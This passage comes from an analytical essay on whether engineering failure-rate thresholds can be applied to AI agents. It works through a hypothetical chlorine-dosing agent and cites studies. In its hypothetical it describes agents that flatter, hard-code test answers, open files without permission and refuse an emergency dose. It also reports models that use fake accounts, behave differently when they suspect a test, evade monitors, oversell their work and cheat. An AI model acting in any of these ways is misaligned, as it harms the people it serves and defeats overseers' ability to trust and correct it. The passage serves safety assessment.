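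A more promising argument for tolerating more risk than any of these lines allow is that AI might prevent other catastrophes, such as pandemics. The experts' median estimates of the chance of a global catastrophe by 2050 are 4.2% from any cause and 2% from AI. Subtracting one from the other suggests, crudely, that other causes account for about 2%. AI would therefore have to prevent nearly every other global catastrophe to roughly offset the risk it adds, and the experts may already have counted some of that help in their estimates.

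## What counts as a failure when the failure is behaviour

The deaths counted in an F-N chart are easy to recognise, but a failure-rate threshold requires somebody to define failure first, which is the second premise of the argument. Under IEC 61508, a unit fails when it can no longer provide a required function or operates in any way other than as required. The requirement is written down, so if the limiter at a water plant should shut the dosing valve within two seconds and takes five, it has failed, whether or not anyone drank the water.

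A behavioural failure occurs when an AI system does something harmful or unauthorised while its hardware and code run exactly as built. This definition is imprecise, because whether an action is harmful depends on what happens afterwards, and it counts as unauthorised only if someone thought to forbid it.

### Hazards without a fault

Carmakers already had a version of this problem, because a camera with no fault can still miss a white lorry against a bright sky. ISO 26262 does not cover the resulting crash, since nothing malfunctioned, but ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, does. It attributes such hazards to an insufficiency, meaning that either the specification left something out or the system cannot perform well enough in some conditions. A triggering condition, such as low sun, then turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such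 as a driver dozing off because the car steers itself.

Teams sort scenarios by whether they know about them and whether the system behaves safely in them. For the dosing agent, the result might look like this:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Ordinary river water, which the agent doses correctly | Snowmelt, when engineers know that the agent doses too little |
| **Unknown** | A rare mineral that nobody has tested and that makes no difference | An odd combination of readings that nobody has tried and that leads to an overdose |

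Engineers deal with known hazards by improving the system or restricting its use, for example by handing control to an operator during snowmelt. They look for unknown hazards through analysis, varied tests and long trials. They can never be sure of finding them all, so they decide in advance how much remaining risk is acceptable and how much trial evidence they would need to support the claim that the risk is within that limit.

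A definition based on hazardous behaviour suits a trained model better than one based on faults. It avoids the question of whether the model "malfunctioned" when it underdosed the snowmelt, but someone still has to decide which behaviour is hazardous. ISO 21448 covers only injury to people, so it excludes a lie or a break-in that injures nobody.

### One bad week, counted four ways

Suppose the dosing agent does four things at one plant in one week.

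The plant manager wonders about cleaning the filters weekly instead of daily. The agent praises the idea in five messages, the manager goes ahead, and several residents fall ill. The company asks the agent for a program that predicts chlorine demand, and promises to accept it if it gets 20 recorded days right. The agent writes a program that looks up the 20 answers, and an engineer deletes it before anyone uses it. Next, the agent finds a technician's password and reads 30 maintenance files it has no permission to open. This causes no harm. Later, sewage enters the river, and an operator correctly asks for a dose above the normal maximum. The agent refuses three times, and the operator raises the dose by hand just in time.

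| Behaviour | Harmful events | Breaches of a written rule | Unwanted actions | Unwanted episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering the manager | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Cheating on the program | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reading files without permission | 0 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Refusing the emergency dose | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1** | **30** | **39** | **4** |

A supplier who wanted a good record would count only harmful events as failures. If a tester counted each action instead, the total would mostly reflect the number of files in the test folder.

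The supplier's choice conflicts with engineering practice. Engineers record a failure when a relief valve sticks during a proof test, even if no vessel burst, because they want to find the fault before a vessel bursts. By the same reasoning, reading the files is a failure even if it caused no harm.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that "impacted real people and organizations". In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) calls the incident serious but says it caused no real-world harm. The failure rate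 is 21% if every unsanctioned run counts, 2% if only the worst run counts, and zero if only harm counts. "Harm" also needs a definition, since pestering a stranger through fake accounts clearly affects them.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that reaches a goal through a shortcut the task should not permit. This definition covers the look-up program, which passed the only written test. AISI had a language model label both whole runs and single actions, so it can count cheating by run or by action. Some runs contained more than one kind of cheating, and every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, and AISI allows that some had genuinely misunderstood the rules. If a rule is ambiguous, the count of failures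 will be unreliable even when someone checks the transcripts carefully.

The failure rate for refusals depends on what they are divided by. Suppose each plant has one such emergency a year and the agent refuses one request in ten. That is one refusal in 365,000 dosing changes, which looks excellent, but it is also a PFD of 1 in 10, at the weakest end of SIL 1. The PFD matters in an emergency, so refusals need a separate count.

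Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) encountered a similar problem when they tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to do the research. Both would get a perfect score if sabotage were the only failure counted, even though they had often not done the work.

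Flattery is the hardest of the four to classify as a failure. Feakins and colleagues note that sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, could amplify bias or cause psychological harm, and that some definitions leave out such harms to focus on catastrophes. No written rule prohibited the agent from agreeing with its manager, and the manager made the decision. To call the praise a failure, a tester has to know what a competent adviser would have said, and competent advisers disagree. The company could measure something narrower, such as how often the agent endorses plans that the company's own engineers have already judged unsafe. This measure would miss much of the flattery, but different testers would get the same number.

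### When a misspecified goal becomes a hazardous event

Suppose a water company tells an AI agent to spend as little as possible on chemicals while keeping the chlorine reading at the plant's outlet within range. This works in cool weather. In a hot summer, the chlorine breaks down in the pipes before it reaches the far side of town. Bacteria grow there while the outlet reading stays normal.

Feakins and colleagues ask when such a goal becomes a hazardous event, and who decides. They suggest several possibilities: when it causes billions of dollars in damage, when somebody could reasonably foresee a certain number of deaths, or only when the system is superintelligent and scheming, meaning that it deliberately deceives people to pursue its own goals. The first possibility comes from Clymer and colleagues' work on AI safety cases, which defines catastrophic harm as billions of dollars in damage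 or thousands of deaths.

Definitions borrowed from safety engineering mostly settle what counts as a failure. A hazard is a potential source of harm, so the badly chosen goal is a hazard from the day the company installs the agent. A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, so one occurs whenever the agent sets a dose too low to protect the far side of town, even if nobody dies and the agent has no bad intentions. Financial losses and deaths count toward the severity rating, which is a separate step.

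The definitions do not specify how many failures this is. The developer has one goal to correct, but in a national heatwave the fleet could set 100,000 inadequate doses a day. A threshold meant to protect residents has to be based on the number of inadequate doses. The definitions also do not specify which harms belong on the list. A regulator or the company still has to choose them, and that choice, made before any testing, affects the failure rate.

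### Evident and hidden failures

Reliability engineers also distinguish evident failures, which someone would notice, from hidden ones, which no one would. In the review that MIRI published, Rogero compares a flat tyre, which a driver notices almost at once, with a flat spare, which may go unnoticed until the driver needs it. A refinery valve that should cut off fuel to a furnace can be stuck open for months without consequences. If the furnace then malfunctions, the result is a deadly fire instead of an expensive shutdown. Evident failures can kill people too, but operators can usually investigate and fix them.

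Proof tests can find hidden failures because a valve that is stuck in operation is also stuck during the test. Rogero worries that training could stop this from being true of AI models. Developers test models with honeypots, staged situations in which a model seems to have something to gain from misbehaving. An obvious next step is to train the model until it stops misbehaving in them. But training reinforces whatever passes the test, and a model can pass either by giving up deception or by deceiving people only where the test does not detect it. Training against visible misbehaviour can therefore turn evident failures into hidden ones. Similarly, if the water company penalised its agent for low chlorine readings, the agent might learn to dose properly, or just to raise the dose shortly before each scheduled reading.

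This argument shows that training can reward concealment, not that it usually does. Much depends on whether concealment is easier to learn than good behaviour, which probably varies by case. Developers can reserve some honeypots for testing, but a model that has learned to recognise honeypots in general would pass those too. Even so, the argument affects how people should interpret a good result. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The risk has fallen at least tenfold if the behaviour has really gone, but if some of it has become hidden, the risk has fallen by less, and we can't tell from the two percentages by how much.

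### Two agents with the same record

Suppose two suppliers each offer the water company an agent, and both agents have made 10,000 changes in a trial without a dangerous one. The first keeps to its limits everywhere. The second keeps to them when its situation has typical features of a test, such as unusually tidy data, but otherwise breaks them to save chemicals.

Suppose the second agent makes a dangerous change 1 time in 1,000 when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test for 95% of its changes during the trial, its failure rate there is 1 in 20,000, so it will more likely than not complete 10,000 changes without a dangerous one. If it suspects a test for only 10% of its changes in service, its failure rate rises to about 1 in 1,100. The fleet would then make about 90 dangerous changes a day, compared with five at the trial rate.

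Comparing failure rates can distinguish a careless agent from a careful one, or show that an update has made an agent worse, as long as both agents or versions face the same conditions. But the rates don't show why an agent behaved well, and here that reason determines how the agent behaves after the trial.

A behaviourist, who judges agents only by what they do, might reply that chlorine, not motive, harms people. The second agent's water is as safe as the first's for as long as it suspects a test, even if that lasts 20 years. Once it stops suspecting one, it will behave differently, and a better test could have found that difference.

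The company has no reason to pay extra for good motives that never affect a dose. But it needs more than a record to predict doses in conditions that the trial did not cover. Two pressure vessels can have identical clean records, yet an engineer who finds a growing crack in one will take it out of service. The crack matters because of what it is likely to cause, and so does an agent's reason for behaving well.

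The better test is also hard to build, because it would have to not look like a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should rely less on testing before release and more on staged deployment and live monitoring. For the water company, that would mean starting at a few plants with limiters fitted and watching closely. This could expose the second agent, but only after it had tried something dangerous at a real plant. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a worse possibility, in which a model that seemed cooperative in testing gathers passwords and resists shutdown once in use, making it harder for operators to act on what they discover.

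### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* described leading models as increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. The 25 experts AISI had interviewed disagreed about whether honeypot results were meaningful.

In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarised the institute's findings from testing new models before release. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese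 news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning. In its own tests, OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

A model's awareness of a test may not change its behaviour, so Anthropic's November assessment of Mythos 5.2 tried to measure whether it did. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached this score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The result also applies to Fable 5.2, which is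 in general use, because *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

Comparing these percentages with older ones to infer a trend would be a mistake. The Institute for Security and Technology gives 29% for the earlier Mythos Preview, but that is the share of transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test, a weaker condition than the one used for the 43%. Awareness also doesn't increase with every new model. Souly and colleagues found less unprompted awareness in the Opus 4.5 preview than in Sonnet 4.5.

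cheema's complaint is that Anthropic says almost nothing about which way awareness changes the model's behaviour, or by how much. Anthropic's published principles for Claude allow it to point out a suspected test but ask it to behave consistently either way. For a water company, that consistency matters far more than whether the agent can spot a test.

The missing estimate makes good results for Mythos 5.2 hard to interpret. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model is less prone to breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment where testers run it. Anthropic rates the model's misalignment risk as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI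 had already disagreed in October about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they recognised tests. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, mkatavic, thinks people are too confident that lower misbehaviour scores mean better alignment.

As a rough illustration with invented breach rates, suppose an older model broke out of its sandbox in 40% of scenarios and a newer one in 3%. Suppose also that the newer model were no better aligned, and that awareness prevented every breach in the scenarios it affected. If awareness affected 43% of scenarios, the breach rate would fall from 40% to about 23%, leaving more than half of the improvement unexplained. If it affected 96%, the rate would fall to 1.6%, and awareness could explain the whole improvement. The 43% and the 96% are real results for Mythos 5.2, but they measure different things and neither comes from a sandbox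 test, so they can't show how much of such an improvement is due to awareness.

Applying ISO 21448 to such a model raises the same difficulty. Engineers move a scenario from unknown to known by testing it, assuming the system will behave the same way when the scenario occurs on the road. If the test affects the behaviour, they have learned how the system behaves under test, but the scenario may still be an unknown hazard on the road.

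Suspecting a simulation can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's July exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A failure rate measured in tests could therefore be too high or too low. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A failure count should include them too, because an agent that mistakes a real situation for a simulation can still harm real people.

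## How much testing a failure-rate target requires

The third premise is that developers can demonstrate the failure rate an agent achieves. If the water company has settled what counts as a dangerous change, and its dosing agent behaves the same whether or not its inputs look like a test, then whether developers can do this depends largely on how many tests they can run.

### The zero-failure rule

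If each change is dangerous with probability p, and changes are independent, the chance of n changes in a row without a dangerous one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company wants a trial long enough that an agent with a failure rate of p would get through it cleanly at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so

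n ≈ 3 ÷ p

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Ladkin and Littlewood apply the rule to the failure rates in IEC 61508. The table shows the upper limit of each level's failure-rate range.

| Level | Clean demands, 95% | Clean demands, 99% | Clean hours, 95% | Clean hours, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 46 | 300,000 (34 years) | 460,000 |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 460 | 3 million (340 years) | 4.6 million |
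| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30 million (3,400 years) | 46 million |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300 million (34,000 years) | 460 million |

The rule also fails many good agents. An agent that exactly meets the target has a 5% chance of passing, one twice as good has a 22% chance, and one ten times as good has a 74% chance. A company that decides in advance to allow one failure needs a longer trial, about 4.7 ÷ p. It can't restart after each failure and present the first clean run, because even a bad agent would eventually produce one.

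### Conditions on the trial

The arithmetic holds only if the testers detect every failure and, as the maintenance-mode example showed, future inputs follow exactly the tested distribution. Ladkin and Littlewood also describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended. Testing with a good signal would not have revealed this dependence, however many hours the program ran without failure.

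Perfect detection is hard to achieve when the failure is a behaviour. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds, because its automated monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor misses a random 20% of failures, the trial has to be only a quarter longer, but a longer trial doesn't help if the monitor always misses one kind of failure. A monitor that wrongly flags one change in a million would also raise 1,100 false alarms in a trial of 1.1 billion changes, and somebody would have to check them all.

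The program must also be effectively stateless, so that one trial does not affect the next. An agent that keeps notes on earlier doses breaks this condition. Ladkin and Littlewood get around this by treating everything between two resets as one trial. If the company wiped the agent's notes every midnight, a trial would be one day at one plant instead of one change.

### Thirty years of the whole fleet

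*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how much testing such rules require for aircraft. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear, and a convincing estimate needs more than one failure.

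The dosing agent is a less extreme case. The oil and gas industry's limit of 10⁻⁴ dangerous changes per plant per year comes to 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ per change. The zero-failure rule requires about 1.1 billion changes without a dangerous one, which would take the whole fleet 30 years, or 46 years for 99% confidence. Residents would be drinking the water throughout the trial, and an agent ten times worse than the limit would probably make a dangerous change within the first few years.

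Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement also takes too long, because the remaining faults rarely cause failures and each takes longer to find than the one before. Butler and Finelli tried this approach with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the projected wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

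Faults that rarely cause failures are barely worth finding. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites Adams's study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred of those faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

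Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered redundancy and good engineering practice as well as testing. Each kind of evidence became insufficient as requirements became stricter, and combining them still fell short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. They objected to aviation practice at the time, which they paraphrased as requiring a very low failure probability, admitting that nobody could prove it, and certifying the software by some weaker method. They preferred deploying such a system while admitting that confidence in it was limited, setting a looser target, or not deploying it.

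The limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing somebody can pay for. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having set a fixed limit, such as a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴, though many people later credited them with one.

### Choosing the denominator

The same limit on the dosing agent can look very strict or quite lax, depending on the unit. The table assumes the agent handles 2,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) for each change.

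| Unit | Limit on dangerous changes | Clean units needed, 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² | 2.2 trillion |
| Change | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 billion |
| Hour at one plant | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 260 million |
| Day at one plant | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 million |
| Copy of the agent, per year | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| Whole fleet, per year | 0.1 | 30 |

Every row describes the same agent and the same 30 years of testing. Both "less than one failure in 700 billion tokens" and "one failure every ten years" accurately describe the agent. A supplier would probably advertise the per-token figure.

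The rows are equivalent only as long as the agent works the same way. If a new version used 10,000 tokens for each change, the same failure rate per token would produce five times as many dangerous changes. If the plants adjusted the dose every 90 seconds instead of every 14 minutes, the same failure rate per change would produce about nine times as many dangerous changes a year. Residents care about dangerous doses per year, so the company should set its limit in those terms and convert it for testing.

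Reported cheating rates on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, depend partly on the denominator. According to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the US standards institute NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis audited 22 models and found it in 37.1% of successful runs, or about 15% of all runs. The audits also used different detection methods and covered different models, so the denominator explains only part of the gap.

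Some evidence can't be turned into a failure rate because it has no denominator. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents reported by users, 121 of them severe, but doesn't give the number of sessions that went well. The list is still useful for learning what goes wrong.

An average can also hide who bears the risk. Zhao argues that reliability depends on the particular user and conditions of use, because two users of the same program may trigger its faults at very different rates. Suppose ten plants draw water from rivers that the agent handles poorly, and each has a dangerous change once in 100 years, while the other 990 have none. The fleet's average is 10⁻⁴ per plant per year, but the towns served by those ten plants face 100 times the limit.

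### Slow systems and fast tests

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. Testers can demonstrate a very low failure rate for a system that acts rarely if they can run each decision much faster than real time, because such a system makes fewer decisions a year. At a tenth of a second per test, demonstrating the aircraft target takes over a million years for a system that acts ten times a second, but 32 years for one that acts hourly and 16 days for one that acts monthly. They thought this would seldom help, because systems that act rarely usually do more work per decision, and checking each answer often takes longer than producing it.

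AI agents come close to this exception. Developers can run thousands of copies at once, whereas Butler and Finelli noted that cost rarely allowed more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant aircraft computer. If a simulated change took ten seconds and the company ran 10,000 copies in parallel, it would finish 1.1 billion changes in 13 days. At one cent each, they would cost $11 million, which is a lot for a water company but not for a large AI developer.

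Checking the answers need not be an obstacle either if a program can do it. Ashmore tested a control program automatically at 320 cases a second on each processor core, and could have run about a million a second without the checker. At the slower speed, 32 cores would get through 1.1 billion cases in about 30 hours. A program can easily check whether a chlorine dose exceeds a fixed limit, but checking whether the agent misled an operator takes human judgement or another AI model, with the detection problems described above.

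The harder problem is deciding what to simulate. A trial of 1.1 billion changes represents 30,000 years at one plant. The unusual combination of sensor readings that the agent always misjudges occurs once in ten years at each plant, so a faithful simulation would include it about 3,000 times, and the agent would fail early in the trial. If the simulation's designers had never thought of that combination, the simulation would omit it, and the agent would pass the trial and then fail at real plants.

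The company could replay real records instead of inventing conditions. Five years of records from every plant would cover 5,000 plant-years, so the company would have to replay each record six times. Repeats help measure how much the agent's responses to a given situation vary, but they add no new situations.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that faster computers had made very long simulated trials feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment and the procedure for judging answers now mattered more than the number of tests. These doubts can easily add more to the expected failure rate than the target allows. If an assessor sees a 1% chance that the simulation omits something that would cause one dangerous change in a million, that doubt alone adds 10⁻⁸, nearly four times the limit.

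So AI agents meet only the speed half of the exception's requirements. A simulated trial works very well for rejecting a bad agent. But a trial with no failures supports a failure rate of one in 365 million only if the simulation is accurate to about the same standard and the agent can't tell it from a real plant.

### Adding prior evidence

Two methods are meant to support strong claims with shorter trials. The first, Bayesian statistics, takes into account what the assessor already knows. Before the trial, the assessor describes their beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called a prior, then updates it with the results. Few people can specify a whole distribution that matches their beliefs. If they pick a convenient curve, they add assumptions that nobody has justified, and after a trial without failures those assumptions can determine the conclusion.

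Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, let the assessor state only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below ε", where ε is stricter than the rate p that the trial must demonstrate. They then search every prior that fits this belief for the one that gives the lowest final confidence. After n clean trials, that worst case is

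confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where θ is the initial confidence. The worst prior assumes that a good agent is only just good enough to have a rate of ε, and that a bad one is only just worse than p, so that a clean trial distinguishes them as poorly as possible.

For the dosing agent, let ε be a tenth of the limit. The fleet would then need the following trial to reach 95% confidence:

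| Initial confidence that the agent is ten times better than the limit | Trial |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 years |
| 80% | 17 years |
| 90% | 8 years |
| 95% | None |

The last row shows that the saving comes from the assessor's prior confidence. An assessor who is already 95% sure needs no trial, and one who is 50% sure gains nothing over the zero-failure rule. To shorten the trial much, the company would need good reason to think that its agent makes less than one dangerous change in 3.65 billion. Zhao and colleagues, writing about self-driving cars, suggest that such confidence could come from verified safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, and from the record of similar systems. A water company might have that evidence for a limiter, but it is hard to see where it would get it for a language model.

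One dangerous change during the trial would also leave the claim with almost no support, because the worst prior would then put all the initial confidence on an almost perfect agent, which would have been very unlikely to fail.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to trials whose outcomes may depend on one another, which would suit an agent with a memory. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) stresses that whether a prior is conservative depends on the claim and on the test results, so an assessor can't use one cautious prior for everything. With these refinements the method represents uncertainty more accurately, but the initial confidence still has to come from elsewhere.

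### Extrapolating from near misses

The second method uses information that a count of failures leaves out. A model that gives a safe answer may still have had a small chance of giving a dangerous one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a given query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query, or by reading the probability that the model assigns to a specific answer.

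Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and Jones and colleagues found that these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The forecast is that it will shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, giving 10⁻⁴·⁵ for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 10⁻³·⁴ for the worst of 100,000. Jones and colleagues make this forecast by fitting a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test, after a transformation that turns this pattern into a straight line.

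They tried it on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's answers may not match what it does as an agent.

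Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of up to 1,000. If that worked for the dosing agent, the company could replace 1.1 billion changes with 1.1 million, which the fleet makes in 11 days. It might also get a warning before anything dangerous happened.

But the company would need a wide margin, since more than a quarter of the forecasts of the worst query were wrong by more than a factor of ten. The method also assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, which is the main weakness of the zero-failure rule too. And it relies on the tail being smooth. If the agent handles a million ordinary readings with almost no chance of error but always fails on one odd combination, it may be impossible to predict that failure from the ten worst ordinary readings.

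The probability of a dangerous dose is also difficult to measure. An agent that reasons before it acts can reach the same dose in countless ways, so testers can't read off the probability directly. They would have to sample repeatedly, and it takes about a million samples to see an event with a probability of one in a million.

### What an update does to the evidence

All these calculations assume that the agent stays the same for the whole trial, but few AI products go unchanged for even a year. If the supplier updates the model every three months, the fleet makes about 9 million changes with each version. Three months without a failure would support a failure rate below one in 3 million. That bound is 120 times looser than the limit and falls in the SIL 1 band when converted to an hourly rate.

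Combining results from different quarters would be valid only if the updates left the failure rate unchanged, but updates are meant to change how the model performs. The supplier may also change the instructions, tools or settings around a model without changing its weights, and Zhao treats these changes as reasons to reassess it.

A version's years of service are still some evidence about how its successor will perform. Zhao and colleagues provide a method for carrying over some of this evidence, in which the assessor states how confident they are about the relationship between the old and new failure rates. They treat a move to a new environment the same way. But they advise against basing safety decisions on a trend of improvement. In self-driving cars, for example, a falling rate of takeovers by the human driver helps a company plan, but it doesn't establish that the next version is safe.

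Simulation is more useful for testing updates, because a developer could repeat a 13-day trial for each one but not a 30-year trial. Repeating the simulation would catch many mistakes that an update introduced, if they showed up in conditions the simulation already covered.

### Measured rates of misbehaviour

Published failure rates for AI agents are much higher than the limit for the dosing agent. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The rate for Claude Fable 5.2 was 4.1% (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). The worst result was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far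 Less Than Rivals*, 2026).

Scenarios like these deliberately give an agent a chance to cheat. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, instead examined 8,600 real coding sessions that were not set up as tests. A language model judged whether the agent had weakened monitoring without permission or overstated its success, and whether the case was severe. The table lists some of these results alongside the PFD bands of IEC 61508.

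| Behaviour | Share of runs or sessions | PFD band containing that number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats (Faisal) | 62.8% | None |
| Gemini 4 Neon cheats (Gray Swan) | 8.0% | SIL 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 cheats (InternetUA) | 4.1% | SIL 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra cheats (Gray Swan) | 0.8% | SIL 2 |
| Severe monitor evasion, public dataset (Zhang) | 1.9% | SIL 1 |
| Severe overselling, Transluce's own sessions (Zhang) | 0.1% | Border of SIL 2 and SIL 3 |

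In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, which would move the rate from too high for any SIL band to SIL 2 or better. This comparison only shows the size of the numbers and doesn't give any model a SIL, for the reasons Redmill set out.

Severe monitor evasion and severe overselling each occurred in nearly 2% of the real sessions in the public dataset, more often than GPT-6.2 Astra cheated when given the chance in staged ones. This comparison is loose because the behaviours and most of the models differ. The difference between Zhang's two datasets is more informative. Severe overselling was about 18 times as common in the public sessions as in those from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. Different users, tasks and models could all have contributed, and a water company could not assume that either dataset's rate applied to its plants.

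Zhang found severe monitor evasion in 0.0% of 3,671 Transluce sessions. Even if that figure is exactly zero and not rounded down, the zero-failure rule supports only the claim that the rate is below about 1 in 1,200.

A staged scenario resembles a demand on a safety function, because it measures how often the agent fails when tempted. To get a yearly failure rate, the company would have to multiply that by how often temptations arise. Suppose the agent faces one strong temptation a year at each plant, gives in 0.8% of the time, and makes a dangerous change every time it gives in. The result is 0.008 dangerous changes per plant per year, 80 times the limit. If such temptations came once a century, the same agent would just meet the limit.

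Testing the agent only on temptations would therefore be more practical. If it faces one temptation a year, it may give in at most 1 time in 10,000, and the company could demonstrate that by running 30,000 temptations in which the agent never gives in, instead of 1.1 billion ordinary changes. But the company would have to know how often the agent faces temptations in real plants, and the 30,000 test situations would have to be representative of those. Running the same few scenarios thousands of times would not be enough. Gray Swan's test has 25 scenarios, and even if they were a random sample of real temptations, passing all of them would show only that the agent gives in to fewer than about 11% of such temptations.

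## Correlated failure across copies of a model

Engineers often meet a strict target by using two ordinary components where one would not be reliable enough. Suppose each water plant has two limiters, each with a PFD of 1 in 1,000, and either can shut the dosing valve. A dangerous dose gets through only if both fail at once. If their failures are independent, that happens on 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ of demands, ten times better than the strict end of SIL 4. The fourth premise of the argument for failure-rate thresholds is that engineers can multiply failure rates in this way for copies of an AI model and the safeguards around them.

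### The beta factor

Two limiters usually share more than their designers intended. One technician may set both to the wrong threshold, or a lightning strike may destroy both circuit boards. In a common-cause failure, several components fail together because of one shared cause. The simplest way to allow for this is to estimate β (beta), the share of a component's failures that would also disable its partner:

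PFD of the pair ≈ ((1 − β)p)² + βp

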